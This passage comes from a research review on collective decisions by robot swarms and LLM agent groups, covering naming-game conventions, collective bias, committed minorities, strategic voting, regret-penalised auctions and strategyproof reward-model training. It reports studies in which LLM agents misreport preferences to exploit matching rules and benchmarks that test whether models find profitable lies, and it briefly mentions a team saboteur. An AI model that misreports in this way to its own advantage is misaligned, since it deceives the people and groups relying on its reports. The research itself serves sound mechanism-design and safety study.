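| 0.82 | 60.2%, 206 s | 61.1%, 94 s | 85.8%, 140 s |

The evolved networks were at least as accurate as both designed rules and always faster than the voter model. On the hardest floors, the voter model was right in 60.2% of runs, partly because 27% of them reached the time limit without agreement. When the swarm did agree, it was right about 82% of the time. The majority rule always produced agreement, but on the wrong choice in 39% of the runs.

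The evolved networks also use the floor sensor when they choose an opinion, while the designed rules use only the neighbours' opinions. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information rather than from a better way of combining opinions.

Kaiser and colleagues also tried rewarding networks for predicting the robots' own sensor readings. They hoped this would speed up decisions, since a swarm that agrees is easy to predict. On floors with a ratio of 0.52, the swarms agreed in only 41 seconds, but they were right half the time. Each network had evolved to return one fixed colour whatever the floor looked like. Such a rule is anonymous, but it violates neutrality and, if all the robots start with the other colour, the Pareto principle.

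### Turning evolved networks into simpler rules

*Learning from Evolution* (Kaiser, 2024) analysed ten evolved networks using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. The neighbours' opinions mattered most in seven networks, the floor sensor in two and the robot's previous opinion in one. The number of messages was nearly always at its maximum, so it gave the robots little information.

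Kaiser then wrote two new rules by hand. Under the first, a robot chooses white if

0.75w + 0.25g ≥ 0.5

where w is the share of its neighbours in favour of white, and g is 1 on a white tile and 0 on a black one. This rule is not neutral. If two of three neighbours favour white, the sum is at least 0.5 and the robot chooses white on any tile. If two of three favour black, it chooses black only when it is on a black tile.

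The second rule corrects this. A robot adopts any opinion that at least three quarters of its neighbours share, and otherwise adopts the colour of the tile beneath it. A robot that has received no messages keeps its opinion. Swapping the colours everywhere now swaps the result.

The next table separates the hardest floors, with a ratio of 0.82, by their more common colour.

| Rule | Correct when black is more common | Correct when white is more common | Seconds to agreement (black / white) |
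|---|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 60.2% | 60.2% | 206 / 206 |
| Majority rule | 61.1% | 61.1% | 94 / 94 |
| Evolved networks (median) | 85.8% | 59.2% | 140 / 130 |
| First handwritten rule | 69.5% | 80.9% | 110 / 103 |
| Second handwritten rule | 77.4% | 75.0% | 108 / 109 |

The 85.8% reported for the evolved networks in the 2023 results came only from floors with more black tiles. On floors with more white tiles, the median network was slightly less accurate than either standard rule. Several networks favour one colour, but this did not show on the easy floors used in evolution, because every network got those right whichever colour was more common. Training on colour-reversed floors therefore did not guarantee neutrality, much as renamed elections did not guarantee it for Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks.

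Averaged over both colours, the second handwritten rule is right 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the evolved medians, and it is faster. At a ratio of 0.67, both are right 92.7% of the time. The evolution was thus arguably most useful for suggesting to the designer that a robot should trust its own sensor when its neighbours are divided. Kaiser notes that the analysis did not reveal the networks' complete strategies, and that the handwritten rules need changes to handle more than two options.

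Later work has also improved on the voter model without training. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) studied cross-inhibition, a rule based on how honeybees choose a nest site. A robot that hears a conflicting opinion gives up its own without adopting the new one, and only robots with no opinion adopt what they hear. The researchers compared this rule with the voter model in simulations and in 24 experiments with 50 real robots.

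Interference, such as stubborn robots or tampered messages, can determine what a swarm chooses when its robots copy one another. Suppose two options are equally good, 5% of all updates come from interference, and 60% of those favour option A. Copying does not change A's share on average, so the interference alone determines where the swarm settles, which is around 60% for A whatever the starting share. If all the interference favours A, every robot will eventually choose A, even if the only source is one stubborn robot.

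With cross-inhibition, the robots still reached a clear majority when interference caused up to about 17% or 40% of updates, depending on how they responded to it. But the majority sometimes favoured the worse option, and the voter model was usually more accurate when there was no interference.

### The naming game

Language models can also reach agreement through local contact. Researchers usually study this with the naming game, in which players meet in random pairs and try to use the same name for something. In the classical version, one player says a name from its list. If the listener has that name too, both players delete all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds it. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the number of encounters N players need to agree grows as N^(3/2), so four times as many players need eight times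 as many encounters. A language model acting as the listener sometimes breaks these rules, either by rejecting a name it already has or by replacing its whole list with a new name.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) let the models decide how to respond. In each encounter, two agents each choose a letter at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent sees its last five encounters in the prompt but is not told that it belongs to a larger group, and nothing rewards agreement across the group.

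Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters settled on one letter with all four models tested, and did so within 15 rounds with three of them. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

When agents had only two letters to choose from, they at first behaved much like robots under the voter model. After one encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched its partner's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. Both responses left it with its partner's letter. Later choices also depended on what the agent remembered from earlier encounters.

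Researchers dispute whether these conventions are really emergent. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's rules to 14 models. Most recognised a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice, so the agents may be reproducing material about such games from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models questioned assumed they had only one partner. If agents always stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. Prior knowledge of the game also does not specify which letter should win.

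In other experiments, the agents' shared preferences explain most of the agreement. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with 12 small open models, and ten of them formed conventions. With five models, the first 20 encounters all matched, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, these groups took 75 to 129 encounters to form a convention, up from 50, the earliest the test could detect one. Each group still settled on a single name, evidently because most of its members preferred it from the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list in every encounter, but their groups still always chose A when the whole alphabet was available, because agents strongly preferred it from the start.

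### A bias that first choices do not reveal

A group can favour one name even if its members show no preference at first. The table gives Flint Ashery and colleagues' results for the letters Q and M. The last two columns show how many agents had to insist on the other letter to overturn an established convention.

| Model | First choices for M | Groups that settled on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
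|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split, yet all 80 groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. This collective bias violates neutrality, because the letters are interchangeable but the groups favor one of them. Claude's result is weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

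The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. Llama 3.1 agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. Agents with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, would have chosen Q equally often without a bias, but they did so only 45.1% of the time. By the third encounter, agents chose M 56.3% of the time overall, and each further match on M strengthened its lead.

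The agents are therefore unbiased only when their memories are empty. If they treated Q and M alike after every possible history, swapping the letters throughout a run would give an equally likely run, and each letter would win half of the time. If a group of identical agents has a collective bias, the individual agents must be biased after some histories, even if their first choices don't show it. To find such a bias, a developer has to test how an agent responds to different histories.

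The bias is stronger in larger groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of the time as the group grew through four sizes. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) likewise found that random drift matters less in larger groups.

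A large group can also reverse its members' initial preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". As in Condorcet's jury theorem, the outcome becomes more certain as the group grows. But here neither word is correct, and the certainty comes from a bias. The experiments rewarded all matches equally, so they don't show whether such a bias could outweigh a difference in quality between options.

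### Committed minorities

A committed minority is a group of agents that always use one name, whatever the others use. To measure how large it must be to convert the rest, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every ordinary agent's memory with successful encounters on one letter, then made some agents always use the other. The smallest committed group that succeeded ranged from 2% (one Llama 3 agent in 48) to 67%, a majority (16 Llama 2 agents in 24). Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

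These thresholds are rough because each condition had ten runs, or three for Llama 3. For the other three models, a minority had to succeed within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time. Among the 12 models Bin Tareaf tested, the threshold was 20% for two and 30% or 40% for five. Two others kept their convention even against a committed minority of 40%.

Committed agents have more influence because they never update, like the agent in DeGroot's model that hardly changes its opinion. This violates anonymity if one treats the letters that agents start with as votes. Five committed Claude agents with M can convert 19 ordinary agents with Q. If five ordinary agents started with M instead, and the committed agents were among the 19 with Q, the vote counts would be the same, but Q would very probably win.

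The Pareto principle can fail as well. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had all settled on Q soon switched to M without any committed agents. The voter model and the majority rule could not produce this switch, because under both a robot adopts only opinions it hears.

An agent's position in a network also affects its power. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents using response probabilities from the same four models as in the study of group size. They tested committed minorities in networks of 10,000 agents, where a few hubs had many more connections than the rest. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections.

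The type of network can change which word wins, though it rarely does. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every type of network. But when 10,000 GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", "she" won every run if any two agents could meet, while "he" won 95% of runs if each agent had only four fixed neighbours.

Fewer connections usually slowed agreement, by up to a factor of 12, but made it possible for one pair of words. Llama agents that could all meet one another never agreed on "young" or "old", whereas agents with four fixed neighbours always did. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, the four-neighbour groups no longer reached agreement, so the result depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

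## Can voting agents manipulate a designed or learned rule?

An agent manipulates a vote when it submits a false ballot to get a result it prefers. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that hardly any designed or learned rule for three or more options can prevent this completely. Rules still differ in how often a false ballot gets an agent a better result and in how much the agent has to know to find such a ballot.

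In the 25-agent profile from the first section, A wins under plurality with 9 votes, and B and C have 8 each. The eight CBA agents like A least. If two of them vote for B, B wins by 10 votes to 9, which they both prefer to A winning. (One agent is enough if the tie-break favours B over A.) Similarly, two of the six BCA agents could elect C by voting for it. But if two agents from each group try this at once, B and C still have 8 votes each and A wins.

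Electing B instead of A would suit the 16 of 25 agents who prefer B, but other lies leave a majority worse off. Under Copeland's rule, C wins if everyone is honest. If two BCA agents report BAC, A beats C by 13 to 12, and each option then wins one head-to-head contest. If the tie-break picks B, the two agents get their favourite, but the 13 agents who prefer C to B are worse off.

Agents that act for different users have an obvious motive for such lies. Agents that all want the correct answer seldom do. (The saboteur in the team experiments had another aim, to make the whole team fail.)

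### Can language models find a profitable lie?

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* tests language models on 600 small elections with five voters and three to five options, divided equally among plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland. In each election, a model plays one voter. It receives its true preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule, and then submits a ballot. A program tries every ballot the model could have submitted, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approved options, to find which ones would have improved the result for the model. In half of the elections, the model can get a better result by misreporting its preferences than by voting honestly.

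An insincere ballot that improves the result counts as a success. An insincere ballot that fails is a near miss if another lie would have worked, and a false manipulation if no lie could have worked. Ballots that the program can't read form a separate category.

Honest ballots are harder to interpret, because the model may have avoided lying or failed to find a lie that would help. Comparing prompts helps distinguish these explanations. One prompt instructs the model to vote sincerely, another instructs it to get the best possible result, a third stresses that honesty matters, and a fourth casts it as a voting expert who should find the best ballot. All four push the model in some direction, however, so they can't show how it would vote without that push. Under plurality, the scoring is also flawed, because it counts a ballot as insincere if it keeps the true favourite first but reorders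 the other options, even though the change can't affect the result.

The paper presents the test without any results for language models, so it does not show how often they find a profitable lie or which rules are hardest for them to exploit. It does calculate that when a profitable lie exists, a random ballot improves the result 22.0% of the time, ranging from 12.8% under Borda to 29.9% under instant runoff.

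Chance explains most of plurality's 26.9%. Plurality counts only first place, so the best lie is any ranking that starts with the right option. A random ranking of three, four or five options starts with that option 33%, 25% or 20% of the time, or 26.1% on average. Borda counts every place on the ballot, so fewer random ballots work.

The closest measured evidence comes from rules that match agents with partners instead of electing a winner. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language models mostly reported their true preferences under two strategyproof procedures. The Boston mechanism is not strategyproof and gives priority to agents that rank a partner first. Under it, agents that lied got better partners at the expense of others. Under another procedure that is not strategyproof, only a few of the lies helped the agents that told them. This exploratory analysis covered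 only three sets of preferences, and the agents knew everyone's preferences. It therefore shows that models can exploit a rule, but not how often they would.

### What a manipulator needs to know

Agents usually have less information than this about the other ballots. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight designed rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Each network casts one voter's ballot, and all the other voters vote honestly. Its inputs are how much its voter values each option and one of six kinds of information about the honest ballots. The table shows each kind of information for the 25-agent profile.

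| Information | In the 25-agent profile |
|---|---|
| Plurality scores | A 9, B 8, C 8 |
| Plurality ranking | A first, B and C tied |
| Majorities | B beats A, C beats A, C beats B |
| Margins | B over A by 7, C over A by 3, C over B by 1 |
| Order of the margins | C over B is the narrowest, B over A the widest |
| Honest winner | A under plurality, B under Borda, C under Copeland |

The network assigns a probability to every possible ranking and submits the most probable one. Training pushes it towards rankings that get its voter the best achievable result. Holliday and colleagues measured the average gain over honest voting and compared it with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

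Borda was highly manipulable, and even small networks learned to exploit it. It is the hardest of the benchmark's five rules to manipulate with a random ballot but one of the easiest for a trained network. Black's rule, which sometimes falls back on Borda, shared some of this weakness. Minimax and Split Cycle resisted manipulation best overall. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majorities in every majority cycle and elects the options that no remaining majority defeats. Instant runoff also resisted well, although an ideal manipulator could exploit it more than it could exploit some of the other rules.

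With two of the three ways of generating elections, large enough networks could profitably manipulate all eight rules when given only the majorities. Adding the margins helped little, except against Borda and Black's rule. Plurality scores were much less useful, and with six options they let networks gain against plurality itself and perhaps, barely, against Borda. Networks given only the winner under honest voting achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain against instant runoff, but they gained almost nothing or lost against minimax and Split Cycle.

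In the third kind of election, voters prefer options that are close to them on a map. In these elections, even the best networks couldn't benefit from manipulating minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores. An odd number of voters can also make manipulation harder, because head-to-head contests then can't tie, which gives a single voter less power. For example, Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10.

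These results don't put an upper limit on how much voters can gain by lying. Some networks did worse than honest voting, even though they could have matched it by always submitting the true ranking, so a better training method might find lies that these networks missed. Holliday and colleagues also leave open what happens when several voters lie, whether together or against one another.

### Regret as a training penalty

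A designer who trains a rule can try to make lying unprofitable during training. The usual measure is regret, the most an agent could gain by misreporting while everyone else's report stays the same:

regretᵢ = (agent i's best result from any report) − (agent i's result from an honest report)

Suppose a CBA agent in the 25-agent profile values C at 10, B at 6 and A at 0, and plurality breaks ties in favour of B. Honest voting elects A. If the agent votes for B instead, B wins. No ballot can elect C, so the agent's regret is 6. A rule is strategyproof if every agent's regret is zero on every profile.

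Most of the research on regret concerns auctions, where strategyproof rules exist because bidders can pay. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is always best. RegretNet, a neural network from *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), learns who gets which items and what each bidder pays. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) describes how its training combines the seller's revenue with a penalty for regret. In simplified form, the loss is

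L = −revenue + λ₁ regret₁ + … + λₙ regretₙ

where the λs set how heavily each bidder's regret counts. To estimate regret, the program starts with some false bids and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that increases the bidder's gain. The network's own weights then change to reduce the gain that remains.

A weak search underestimates regret. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10, the only rival bids 6, and the winner pays its own bid. Honest bidding gains the bidder nothing, while a bid just above 6 gains almost 4, so the regret is almost 4. A search limited to bids of 8 or more would give a regret of 2.

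*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested three trained auction networks with one another's search settings. The table gives the regret found, in thousandths, for auctions with three bidders and ten items.

| Search settings | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |
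| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |

RegretFormer's own search starts from a single false bid and found a regret of 5.17 in RegretFormer. ALGnet's search, which starts from 300 bids and adjusts them in smaller steps, found 28 times as much in the same network. But ALGnet's search found the least regret in RegretNet, so no search setting was best for every network.

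Thorough searches also take a long time. For ALGnet with five bidders, a three-hour search found a regret of 0.00015, and a 217-hour search found 0.00524. You et al. propose searching for the best lie about one item at a time and using the results as starting points, which takes only a few hours. The resulting estimate is still a lower bound, because a better lie may exist. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) reports that its search found no regret in one of its trained auctions, but warns against treating such a figure as proof that there is none.

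Manipulation is easier to check when agents vote on a short list. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, so a program can try them all and compute regret exactly for any one profile, as the benchmark for language models does. It can't do this for every profile, so even if a trained rule has zero regret on a million sampled profiles, an agent may still gain by misreporting its preferences in another.

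### Training a rule against strategic voters

Li and colleagues trained their election network together with a second network that plays the strategic voters. The strategy network turns a voter's true values for the options into the scores that the voter submits. Limits on the scores stop a voter from gaining influence simply by submitting larger numbers. Training alternates between two aims:

1. The program holds the election network fixed and adjusts the strategy network to increase each strategic voter's own expected benefit.
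2. The program adjusts the election network to increase the expected welfare of the whole group, given the scores it now receives.

On average, 20% of the voters are strategic and the rest are honest. Depending on the experiment, strategic voters know only their own values, or everyone's values, or the result that honest voting would produce.

Training new strategic voters against the election network after its own training has stopped tests whether its resistance lasts. With private information, the hardened network produced higher welfare in every setting than one trained only on honest votes. It resisted strategic voters who knew everyone's values in six of nine combinations of dataset and welfare measure, but it did not consistently resist those who knew the honest result.

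The last two results suggest that the simulated attackers were weaker than they could have been. Attackers who knew every voter's values could use the election network to calculate the honest result, so if they did worse than attackers who were given that result, they probably didn't make full use of their information. As with regret in auctions, a network that withstands one attack may fail against a better one.

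Resilience here is also weaker than strategyproofness. It means the network still chooses options with high welfare even if some voters gain by lying. Strategic voting reduced welfare in all the experiments, and each voter lied only for its own benefit, not as part of a coordinated group. Li and colleagues compared the hardened network with an ordinary version, but not with Borda or minimax under the same attack, so the experiments don't show whether training protects better than choosing a resistant designed rule.

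### Rules that leave nothing to gain

Auction designers can guarantee that honest bidding is the best strategy by restricting what a network can learn. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) notes that auctions trained with a regret penalty are only approximately strategyproof. It instead trains the numbers in a formula that makes honest bidding best whatever those numbers are. According to An and Du, such restrictions may exclude some auctions that an unrestricted network could learn.

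Voting rules can offer a similar guarantee if they use chance. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017) gives two examples, based on a 1977 theorem by Gibbard. Randomised Borda elects each option with probability proportional to its points. Randomised Copeland draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
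| Randomised Borda | 26.7% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Randomised Copeland | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Under ordinary Borda, an agent that prefers C to B and B to A could help C by reporting CAB. Under randomised Borda, this lie only moves one of the 75 points from B to A, which shifts 1.3 percentage points of probability to an option the agent likes less. Randomised Copeland considers only two options at a time, so an agent can't do better than vote for the one it prefers.

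The drawback of randomising is that bad options sometimes win. Randomised Borda elects A more than a quarter of the time, although 14 of the 25 agents rank it last. With m options, randomised Copeland elects the Condorcet winner with probability 2/m, or 20% for ten options, because that option appears in m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

Training could still set, for example, how often each of these two rules is used. The mixture would remain strategyproof as long as its probabilities didn't depend on the current ballots. Haghtalab and colleagues also show how to combine randomised Borda with voting weights that depend on past performance, so that over many decisions the group does almost as well as its best member. For any fixed set of weights, no agent can gain by lying in the current vote. But if the weights depend on past votes, agents may lie to change their future weights.

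### Voting to shape the next rule

Li and colleagues succeeded most consistently when the election network kept learning alongside the strategic voters. They compare this to a designer who adjusts the rule after every election. However, their simulated voters cared about only one election, and voters who expect the rule to learn from their ballots have a further reason to lie.

The weighted majority algorithm, for example, reduces an agent's weight after each mistake. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) considers agents that report probabilities and want to keep their weight high. Whether these agents benefit from lying depends on how the algorithm measures error. Suppose an agent believes there is a 70% chance that the answer is yes. If the error is the distance between the report and the truth, an honest report has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a report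 of 100% has an expected error of only 0.30, so the agent does better by exaggerating. If the algorithm squares the distance, honesty is best, with an expected error of 0.21 compared with 0.30 for a report of 100%.

Exaggeration can hide useful information. If one agent considers yes 95% likely and another considers it 45% likely, their average is 70%, which favours yes. If they instead report 100% and 0%, the average is 50% and the group is tied.

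Squaring the error doesn't remove the incentive completely. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) points out that an agent's influence depends on its share of the total weight, and therefore also on how the other agents do. Suppose three agents have equal weights, the algorithm halves the weight of any agent that is wrong, and the first two vote yes. The third thinks yes is 52% likely. If it also votes yes, its share stays at 33.3% whatever happens. If it votes no, its share rises to 50% if it is right and falls to 20% if it is wrong. The average is 0.48 × 50 + 0.52 × 20 = 34.4%, so voting against its own belief increases its expected influence.

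*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that an update removes this incentive for the next decision if each agent's new share changes in a straight line with its own error. One such update is

new share = old share × (1 + η(L − ℓ))

where ℓ is the agent's error, L is the average error weighted by the agents' shares, and η sets the speed of learning. In the example with η = 1/2, voting no would give the third agent a share of 44.4% if right and 22.2% if wrong. The average is 32.9%, so the agent does better by voting yes.

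A rule can encourage honesty without losing much accuracy. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms that make honest reports best for agents that look only one decision ahead, while the group's average performance approaches that of its best member. (In the titles cited here, "regret" means how far the group falls behind that member, not what an agent gains by lying.) On forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, these algorithms did about as well as standard ones. The paper also gives an algorithm that makes honesty best for agents that plan further ahead, and it worked well in experiments. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) studies the same problem of agents that plan ahead.

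Besides weights, agents can influence how a rule changes over time. An and Du describe research on sellers who keep adjusting their auctions in response to past bids. Bidders can learn to exploit this without knowing exactly how the seller adjusts, for instance by bidding low now to get lower prices later. An and Du list protection against such manipulation as an open problem.

Reward models face a similar risk, because the judges' comparisons determine how the chatbot answers later. In the 25-agent profile, Bradley-Terry training gives B the highest score, with 28 wins to C's 27. If two CBA judges falsely rank B below A, B's wins fall to 26 and C comes first. The chatbot then learns to give the answer those two judges like best. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a strict standard for such training, under which no judge can gain by misreporting, and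 a looser one that limits any judge's gain to a small amount ε.
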